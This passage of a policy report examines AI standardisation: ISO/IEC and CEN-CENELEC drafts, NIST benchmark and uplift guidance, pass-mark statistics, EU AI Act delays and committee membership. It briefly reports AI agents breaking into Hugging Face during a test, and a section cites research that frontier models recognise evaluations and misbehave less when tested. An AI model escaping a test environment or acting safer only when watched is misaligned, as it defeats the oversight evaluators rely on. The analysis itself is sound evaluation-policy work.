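| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data to include in reports of AI incidents | Approved project, June 2026 |
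| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation of large language models | Preliminary, January 2026 |

SC 42 is also working on test methods for language models in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. The guidance on generative AI is the furthest along of the projects in the table, but its subject is much broader than frontier models and includes, for example, the risks to a company that uses a small model to write product descriptions.

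The proposed standard ISO/IEC 26200 is narrower than its title suggests. It covers open language models and excludes proprietary ones, so as written it would leave out the main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Records from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia show that a vote on the proposal closed in December 2025 and that the project was back at the preliminary stage by late January, so it presumably didn't win enough support.

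Government institutes are working on narrower guidance. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements.

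The risks that arise during development are a strong argument for frontier-specific rules. Product safety standards focus on what happens after a product reaches its users, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a related gap at OpenAI, where outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A general risk process could cover both dangers, but only if someone thought to look for them before release.

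Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to go further by setting safety and robustness standards and requiring government testing before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft, too, wants the standards to build on existing industry practice rather than start again.

### What would settle the question

Ziosi and colleagues compared texts, but a study comparing the decisions people make when using them would be more decisive. Researchers could give ten independent teams the same frontier model and test results, and ask five to follow ISO/IEC 23894 and five to follow the EU's Code. If both groups found the same dangers and made similar release decisions, a committee could keep the general standard and add technical guidance. If the teams using the general standard missed important dangers, or disagreed much more among themselves than the other teams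 did, that would be good evidence that frontier models need their own standard.

Developers' internal records offer a quicker check. They should show whether, before the incidents of summer 2026, developers had listed an escape from a test environment as a risk, how likely they thought it was, and which safeguards they chose. If a developer had followed a general risk process carefully and still missed the danger, the case for a separate standard would be stronger. A longer list of frontier risks wouldn't have helped a developer that identified the danger but did too little about it. The AI Office can demand these records from developers that sell models in the EU, so it could check them even if the companies never publish them.

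## Can safety testing be standardised yet?

Suppose the CV-screening company is choosing between two language models. One developer reports that its model gives safe answers to 96% of test questions, and the other reports 91%. The first developer may have asked easier questions. If both had followed the same method, the company could compare the figures, and an auditor could repeat the tests to check them.

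Supporters of the measurement approach worry that a committee will standardise a test before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. Once passing brings a legal or commercial reward, developers have a strong reason to train their models to pass, and customers may take the result as proof of safety. If the test misses a danger, every laboratory that follows the standard will miss it too, while laboratories using their own methods would at least make different mistakes.

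Both sides may be right about different parts of testing. An evaluator has to decide what to measure, find suitable questions, run the test, grade the answers, estimate the score's uncertainty and judge whether the score is good enough. Experts could agree on the statistics fairly soon but still disagree for years about the pass mark.

### What institutes and committees are writing

Automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the results, are probably the easiest tests to standardise. NIST's AI center released draft guidance on them, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems and covers three stages: setting the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST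 took comments until 31 March and doesn't seem to have published a final version. It asked readers which practices were established and which were emerging, so it evidently didn't consider the matter settled.

One response, Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each give bad answers to 20 of 200 questions. The first fails on the same 20 every time, while the second fails on a different 20 in each run. A company can find and block the requests the first model handles badly, but it can't predict where the second will fail.

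The international network of government institutes, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, has been working on the same subject. Its members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. In July, NAAIMES (2026) published a best practice document, but it does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and tests of AI agents, which involve extra choices such as which software connects the model to its tools and how to isolate the test environment. These are large omissions for safety, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were working as agents.

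ISO and the IEC are covering some of this in their 42119 series and related documents:

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119, part 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| Part 7 | Red teaming | Approved project, April 2025 |
| Part 8 | Quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text | Approved project, with a working group's draft |
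| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Overview of benchmarking for the quality of AI systems | Published in July 2026 |

Part 2 adapts ordinary software testing to AI. According to iTeh's catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, it is meant to help testers produce repeatable tests and records that an auditor can use. According to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the red teaming document covers any AI technology and gives guidance on choosing objectives and on planning and carrying out an attack.

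Part 8 matters most for language models. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. DIN dates the project's start to September 2025, and Z/Yen names James Gealy of SaferAI as its editor. The scope of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* includes requirements and guidance, as well as methods for interpreting results, which NAAIMES left out. But the title covers only systems that take text and return text, and developers now also sell agents that move files or spend money.

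Parts 7 and 8 are due to become technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still developing and reviews after three years instead of five. That seems a sensible compromise, because laboratories can try out a common text before anyone treats the methods as final. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) is a technical report, a still weaker form that contains information but no requirements.

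### The margin around a pass mark

Under a hypothetical standard, at least 90% of a model's answers must be safe. An assessor asks 200 questions, and the model answers 180 of them (90%) safely. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. That gives about 4.2 percentage points for 200 questions and about 1.9 for 1,000, the number that China's chatbot standard suggests.

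The margin matters most for models close to the threshold:

| | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range around a score of 90% | 85.8% to 94.2% | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 88% scores at least 90% | About 23% | About 3% |
| Safe answers needed for the whole range to be above 90% | 187 (93.5%) | 918 (91.8%) |

A developer whose model falls short, at 88%, therefore has almost a one-in-four chance of passing the smaller test. If it can retake the test with new questions, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 54%. If a standard specifies a pass mark but not the number of questions or attempts, a developer can easily meet it by retaking the test until its model passes.

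The committee could require the whole range to be above 90%, as in the last row. That protects the public better, but a model with a true rate of 92% would fail the 200-question test about three times in four. Its developer could pay for a longer test, which might be expensive if experts have to grade each answer. Someone has to decide whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt, which isn't a statistical question.

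The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and the grading is correct. Suppose the 200 questions are 50 situations, each worded in four ways, and the model always gets all four wordings right or all four wrong. The test then contains only 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin is about 8.3 points. If a model answers safely 85% of the time and the grading software misses a third of the unsafe answers, the measured score will average 90%, however many questions the assessor adds.

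NIST's document AI 800-3 proposes a better way to calculate the uncertainty. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that account for differences between questions. NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates how difficult each question is and how well a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. It should help with the 50 situations if the analyst knows which questions belong together, but it can't correct for a grader that misses bad answers.

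### Keeping the questions secret

Leaked questions cause a different error. If 40 of the 200 questions were in a model's training data, and it answers all 40 safely but only 88% of the other 160, its expected score is 90.4%. The leak has lifted the score over the pass mark without making the model any safer in ordinary use.

NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to prevent this. In the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment without ever giving developers the test data. According to NIST's road map (2026), a public leaderboard will show the dataset, the scores and measures of their uncertainty.

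NIST's programme began with three tests and results for one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, in four phases without fixed dates. The first three concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, so they measure technical performance and don't cover misuse or loss of control. In its *FAQs*, NIST advises against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may be possible once there are many datasets.

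When an organiser withholds test data, outsiders can't check it for badly written questions or wrong answers in the marking key. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring an independent reviewer to see the whole test and the organiser to publish a few retired questions. It could also limit how many versions of a model a developer may submit, because a developer that sees enough scores can tune its model to the test without reading the questions.

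### Whether a test measures the danger

Even a precise score on secret questions can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of people describing a model's accuracy on a benchmark of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". A regulator needs to know whether a model that scores well on chemistry questions would help someone make a weapon.

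*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such problems are. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half set out to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. The review covered academic papers, and a government institute's secret tests could be better, but many developers and buyers rely on public benchmarks like these. If a standard adopted one of them, models could officially pass a test for a quality that the test's creators hadn't clearly defined.

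Specialised safety benchmarks may do better because they have a narrower purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October on DualChem, which Scale AI produced with NIST's AI center to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But testing what a model knows doesn't show how much more people can do with it. To find that out, researchers have to give the model to people.

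Studies of this kind measure uplift. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, explains that they are usually randomised trials, in which researchers assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it, then compare how well they do. The closest thing to a model for a biology standard is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in recovering a virus from genetic material. They assigned 77 to use language models and the other 76 to use only the internet. They had registered their plan in advance.

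Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

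The trial's finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a developer's model is safe, because the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. On a rough calculation, the 95% range for the difference in completion rates runs from nine points worse with AI to six points better, and a gain of six points would nearly double the internet group's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A standard for uplift studies should therefore require researchers to state in advance how large an effect would worry them, and to recruit enough people to detect it.

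Later work has also changed the interpretation of the trial. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces of DNA but only 12 finished, so the group seemed to have chosen the right materials and then failed at the lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the research groups SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 people had used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on work could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

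Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. So some of the protection people had attributed to the difficulty of laboratory work may have come from the models' errors. The new analysis can't prove that better advice would have led to more successes, since the people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. But it was possible only because the original team kept detailed records, which is a good argument for requiring such records in a standard.

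NIST is accepting comments on SP 2400-801, its November draft about measuring uplift, until 22 February. How to measure uplift is still debated. Randomised trials are well established in medicine, but Paskov and colleagues think researchers haven't sufficiently examined how such trials work with frontier AI. A developer may replace a model halfway through a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. Choosing a comparison group is also difficult, because an ordinary internet search now often returns an answer written by AI. If researchers allow those answers, both groups are using AI, but if they ban them, the trial doesn't measure uplift over the internet as it is now.

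### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The test was precise and repeatable, which made it predictable and therefore easier to cheat.

Language models may behave more safely in tests than in real use, even if nobody programmed them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models misbehaved less when they took a situation to be a test. These findings don't show how often this happens outside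 experiments, and a model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But the effect on a score could be large. If a model recognises 60% of the test questions and answers all of those safely, and answers 80% of the others safely, it would score 92% on the test but answer only 80% of questions safely in real use.

Asking more questions wouldn't help, and standardisation could make matters worse if it led to thousands of tests with the same recognisable format. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but developers are also making models better at noticing details. The European Union responded to the car problem by adding emissions tests on the road from 2017. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with a sample of its behaviour in ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy. A standard could require that comparison now, though it can't yet specify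 how small the difference has to be.

### What a standard could settle now

Rules for reporting test results look ready to standardise. OpenAI's guidance already covers details such as the model's version and tools, and evaluators can add the number of attempts, the grading method and the uncertainty of the score for any test. They can do this without knowing which dangers matter most, and the CV company could then see at once whether the two developers had tested their models in the same way. Rules for sample sizes, repeat attempts and withheld data are nearly as uncontroversial.

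A standard can specify how red teaming is done, but it can't ensure that different teams get the same results. Two skilled teams may find entirely different flaws, and a team that finds none may lack skill. A standard could still use the differences between teams to estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, including five that the first team also found. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and the same calculation gives 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 flaws, of which the teams have found 30. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so the true number is probably higher, but even a rough estimate is more useful to a buyer than a certificate that red teaming took place.

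Pass marks are reasonable where people broadly agree on what counts as a failure and a single failure does limited harm, as when a chatbot insults a user. They are much harder to defend for dangerous abilities, because nobody has shown which benchmark score corresponds to a given amount of uplift, and the main biology trial was too small to detect a doubling in success. A committee that set a threshold today would have to guess and should at least label the number provisional.

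Tests of agents and tests for deception are the furthest from being standardised. An agent's result can change with the tools and time it is given, and evaluators are still learning which of these matter. A good score on a deception test is ambiguous, because a model could get it either by being honest or by recognising the test.

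## Can standards arrive in time and stay current?

Rules for reporting test results may be ready to standardise now, but a committee could need three years to agree and publish them. That could leave companies without a standard when their legal duties begin, and the standard may suit AI systems that are already a few years old when it is published.

### How the European deadlines slipped

The European Commission gave CEN and CENELEC just under two years to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed that deadline and then a second one, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the AI Act. In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) forecast delays, but also forecast that drafts would go out for public consultation that summer. The first of the requested standards reached that stage on 30 October.

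| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission updates the request and allows until August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline missed, CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties |
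| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go to enquiry |
| 27 July 2026 | The delay becomes law |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, takes legal effect |
| 30 May 2027 | Forecast publication of the logging standard |

Part of the delay was outside the committee's control, because legislators didn't agree on the final text of the Act until 2024. But reaching consensus was also slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that two drafts went to an internal ballot in June 2025 and drew many comments, which experts then had to work through in meetings.

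The drafts also depend on each other. CEN's logging draft takes its definitions of harm and hazard from the risk management draft. If the risk management experts change a definition after their enquiry, the logging experts may have to revise their text too. The logging draft was due to reach enquiry in February 2025 but got there more than 15 months late.

CEN forecasts that it will publish the logging standard three months after the Commission's request expires. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At the same speed, it would cite the logging standard around 1 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The CV-screening company could prepare from the draft, but would have only those three months to adapt its software to the final text. The drafts on bias and datasets may come even later. In November 2025, ETUC expected only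 working drafts of them, "tentatively", that December (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made it easier to skip the formal vote, the second ballot on a draft. CEN's ordinary rules allow a draft to skip this vote only if the enquiry is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes.

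CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exception for the late AI standards. After a positive enquiry, the committee could publish a draft without a formal vote and address the comments in the next version. For example, if a country pointed out that the logging draft let companies delete records too early, the committee could publish the standard with that flaw and correct it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the flawed part.

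CEN and CENELEC also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would see these drafts for information and final comments before the enquiry. ETUC's November newsletter reports that some experts objected and that the committee's chair drew up a plan that took account of their concerns. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

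On 30 September, CEN and CENELEC had also stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested drafts had been through enquiry and the experts had dealt with the comments. They accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a market need, so the late standards were now delaying work on other subjects.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

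On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have made the start of the duties depend on when the standards and other support were ready. Legislators set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

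The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 contains the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's main list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation that delayed the duties for hiring software came into force only six days before they would have begun. In its preamble, legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of standards, common specifications and guidance, and by the late creation of the national authorities that would enforce the Act. They wrote that going ahead without these could significantly raise the cost of compliance.

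The delay will have a lasting effect on some products, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. If the CV company releases the version with the 18-point gap in November 2027, it can still sell that version in 2031 without the Act's risk management or logging. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply before the release. Discrimination law applies either way, but the company now has a reason to release its software early and avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would close the gap. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

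### Machinery leaves the direct regime

The Omnibus also changed which law covers AI in machines, such as an emergency brake that stops a forklift when it detects a person. Manufacturers would have had to follow both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. To reduce the overlap, legislators moved machinery to a part of the Act's first annex where those requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, logging and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

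Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They attribute it to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and argue that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. They imagine a forklift whose brake fails to detect a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Act would have required such records, but nobody knows yet exactly what the Machinery Regulation will require.

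The transition creates real uncertainty, but the immediate loss of protection is smaller than Ståhl and Romani's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests. The high-risk duties for AI in lifts don't start until August 2028 either. If the Commission finishes on time and transfers the requirements in full, machinery will be covered from the same date, but it could finish late or leave something out. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, though Ståhl and Romani are right that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

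### Was the delay justified?

Industry argues that duties are unworkable without standards. In August 2026 the CV company would have had to prove that its software was accurate enough, with no agreed method and perhaps no national authority to advise it. It might have paid a consultant €50,000 to design procedures and then had to replace them when the standards appeared. A cautious company might have withdrawn its product and lost its customers to a competitor that ignored the law.

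Unions and civil society groups object that the start of public protection came to depend on a private timetable. Legislators had set the date, but CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, missed their deadlines. The Act has always let companies comply without a standard. The Commission could also have written common specifications, but in public it showed little interest in doing so.

Supporters of the delay can reply that the Commission would have needed the same scarce experts to write those specifications, and that a duty protects few people if no authority can enforce it. Opponents can answer that authorities could have started by enforcing the clearest duties, such as keeping records, and been lenient with companies that had honestly tried to comply.

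The lack of standards was a good reason to delay some duties, but a weaker reason to delay them all together. A provider can follow EN 18286 on quality management now, more than a year before the Act requires it to have a quality management system. Legislators could have started that duty in early 2027 and started the accuracy duty later.

The fixed dates are still better than the Commission's first proposal, under which slow drafting could have postponed the law automatically. The duties for hiring software will now start in December 2027 even if half the standards are missing, unless legislators change the date again. A committee that expects another extension has less reason to hurry, but so far there is little sign that the extra time has slowed the work. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), ETUC didn't expect the package to have much effect on the work, and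 three more drafts went to enquiry the following May.

### How quickly standards age

Language models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mid-2025 models made in the biology trial. CEN and CENELEC took nearly a year just to move EN 18286 from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If a standard written in mid-2025 had listed the errors testers should look for, part of the list would have been out of date before the standard had legal effect.

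Even basic vocabulary can fall behind. In October 2025 the international committee SC 42 was still planning to add terms for AI agents to ISO/IEC 22989, its 2022 terminology standard. Portail Qualité still listed the 2022 edition in July 2026, the month AI agents broke into Hugging Face. European legislators were faster in this case. The Omnibus includes a code for notified bodies that assess emerging types of AI, "including Agentic AI", and the Commission can update the list of codes without a new law.

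Process requirements go out of date more slowly. In 2030, a company will probably still need to keep test records and name someone responsible for risks, whatever its models can do by then.

### Faster votes

CEN and CENELEC are speeding up the procedure for all European standards. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out two rounds of changes. From the last quarter of 2026, formal votes take four weeks, as do most votes on new projects. An enquiry can start with only the English text, and translators finish the French and German versions during its first four weeks.

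From early 2027, experts may start drafting while countries are still voting on whether to approve the project. Drafts that pass the enquiry stage will also be published directly by default. This is more cautious than the October 2025 exception, because the committee must first consider all the comments and any technical change still requires a formal vote. The committee has six weeks to choose the next step, and if it doesn't reply, publication goes ahead.

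These changes would probably have saved EN 18286 little time. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. Publishing the draft directly after the committee's six weeks might have saved about four months, but the committee changed the text after the enquiry, so the draft would probably have needed the formal vote anyway. The larger delay came earlier, in the 29 months between the Commission's request and the start of the enquiry. Earlier drafting would shorten that delay, but only by the few weeks that the approval vote takes.

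Short review periods mainly burden organisations with few experts. A large company can assign someone to read a long draft within four weeks, while a trade union may have one person following several committees. A works council that needs the French translation could lose the first four weeks of an enquiry, and the enquiry for EN 18286 lasted only twelve weeks.

### Shorter documents and replaceable tests

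Committees can also publish a document that needs less agreement than a full standard, such as a technical specification. Like the EU's Code of Practice, however, a technical specification gives no presumption of conformity, so it provides less legal certainty.

Short documents can be late too. In 2025, JTC 21 approved work on a technical report to help companies prepare while they waited for the delayed standards. Portail Qualité still listed the report as under development in July 2026.

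A more promising remedy is to separate the requirements from the tests, which go out of date faster. A process standard could require the CV company to test for unfair differences before each release, set a limit and keep the results. A shorter document would describe the test, and the committee could replace that document every year without reopening the process standard. JTC 21 already does this to some extent, with separate drafts on risk management and on evaluating computer vision.

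The difficulty is deciding when a new test takes effect. Under a common rule, which CEN's logging draft repeats, a dated reference to another standard means only the edition cited, while an undated reference means the latest one. Suppose a process standard contains an undated reference to a test with a pass mark of 90%. The CV company's software scores 92% on the 2028 test but 86% on a harder version published in 2029. The company would no longer conform, although its software hadn't changed. If the Commission had cited the process standard, it would also have given legal effect to a test it had never examined.

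A dated reference avoids both problems but keeps the old test in force until the committee updates the process standard and the Commission cites the new edition. One compromise would let companies use either test for a year while the Commission reviews the new one. If each review took three months, as the review of EN 18286 did, the committee could replace the test every year. Replacing it every quarter, as the company behind AIUC-1 does with its standard, would be too fast, because the next version would be ready by the time the Commission had approved the previous one.

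## Who writes the standards, and who may read them?

Faster procedures leave outsiders less time to object to a draft, which matters more if the draft settles questions that aren't purely technical. Tests can show how many people a hiring tool disadvantages, for example, but they can't determine how many is acceptable. The CV-screening company allowed a gap of five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of people with and without a long career break. If 10,000 qualified people with career breaks apply through the software each year, a gap of that size keeps about 500 of them off a shortlist. A two-point limit would reduce that to 200.

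Sceptics argue that setting these limits is a political choice that private committees should not make. Voters can replace legislators who set a bad limit, and a court that sets one has to publish its reasons. JTC 21, the European committee drafting the AI Act's standards, is not accountable to voters and keeps its minutes private, and many of its members work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

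A few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules for high-risk systems. They added that the European Parliament would have no binding veto over those rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, later analysed the legislation, interviewed experts, and concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the "challenging legal and political questions" that the Act's requirements raise.

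That prediction fits the draft on risk management, which lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. Leaving this choice to companies is a political decision, and a convenient one for them, though supporters could say the committee stayed within its mandate by not setting a level. Legislators share the blame because they wrote "acceptable" into the Act without defining it. They could have set limits for particular uses, as American agencies did for hiring in 1978.

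### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one. The committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for the list, so the researchers searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved. They found 143:

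| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the report, campaigner Bram Vranken said that Big Tech was "effectively setting its own rules".

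The count doesn't show that. About 13 of the corporate representatives, nearly a quarter, worked for American companies, roughly as many people as came from civil society. Four worked for Huawei, and more than half for European firms. The list was incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for a corporation or consultancy, the corporate share would fall to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to about 68%.

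The report's interviews are more worrying than its numbers. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so send experts through several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the work, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft that everyone else works from.

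Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to just over ten people and was arguing for a position, so we can't tell from these accounts how often such things happen. But the committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

The official figures are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants. In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or some members may not have answered. The difference may also depend on whether self-employed consultants count as independents. If the campaigners had not counted the 24 people from consultancies as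 corporate, their figure for the corporate share would have been 38% instead of 55%.

Outsiders can't settle this because the results are on a platform that only participants and a few officials can use. Even the officials see only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

### What it costs to take part

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in representing interests that might otherwise go unheard, and the EU pays them to do it. The European Commission gives these annual averages, which cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI:

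| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
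| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The first row is awkward for the campaigners because an organisation for small firms leads the group that drafts some of the most important standards. Leading the group helps the organisation set the agenda but doesn't let it dictate the text.

The Commission's own 2025 evaluation found that EU funding mostly covered these organisations' costs. They still struggled with how long the work takes and how unevenly their allies take part in national committees. They can comment and propose text but can't vote on adoption.

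Everyone else has to join through a national body, usually for a fee, though staff time probably costs more. Suppose the CV company lent its lead engineer to the committee for one day a week over three years. At €500 a day and 45 weeks a year, that would cost €67,500 before travel. The average StandICT grant of roughly €8,000 would cover about an eighth of that. A large software company can treat this as an ordinary cost of dealing with regulators, but a company with 20 employees loses a fifth of its best engineer's time.

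In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) call for more pluralism, and especially for much more participation by academics. But they also point out that standards come out of conflict and compromise between different interests and don't necessarily serve a single cause. Companies' interests also differ. A hospital-equipment maker that already follows strict safety rules, for example, may want demanding AI standards because its less careful competitors would have to catch up.

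### Votes, comments and the Commission's check

In The European Files, the standards bodies defend their process by saying that it rests on consensus and gives academia, industry, societal representatives and small firms a voice. National delegations adopt the standards, so no company has a vote, however many experts it sends.

That protects the process better against a single company than against industry as a whole. The campaigners also looked at the national committees on AI, and Kroet reported that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. A national vote may therefore reflect much the same balance of interests as the drafting group.

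Anyone can read a draft standard during its public enquiry and send comments through a national body, and the committee changed EN 18286 after its enquiry. By then, however, experts have usually argued over the draft for years, so a charity may get one clause changed but is too late to change the whole approach to risk.

Outsiders learn little about a draft standard before the enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, says that all projects in progress are confidential and refers questions to readers' national standards bodies. Regulation 1025/2012 has an article on the transparency of standards, but CEN describes its duty under that article as providing drafts to the other European standards bodies, not to the public.

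The European Commission's check before citation is the most important safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft, which is more public supervision than the planned American Standards Authority would have. But the Commission says it may not interfere in technical content if a standard satisfies the law. Officials could easily reject a standard that left out human oversight. They would find it much harder to reject a limit of five points in favour of two, the kind of choice sceptics call political, because the Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

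### Two rulings on what a standard is

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide whether these privately written documents are law. In the first case, a contractor had built a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed stone under the building contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The contractor sued the stone's supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for crushed stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard.

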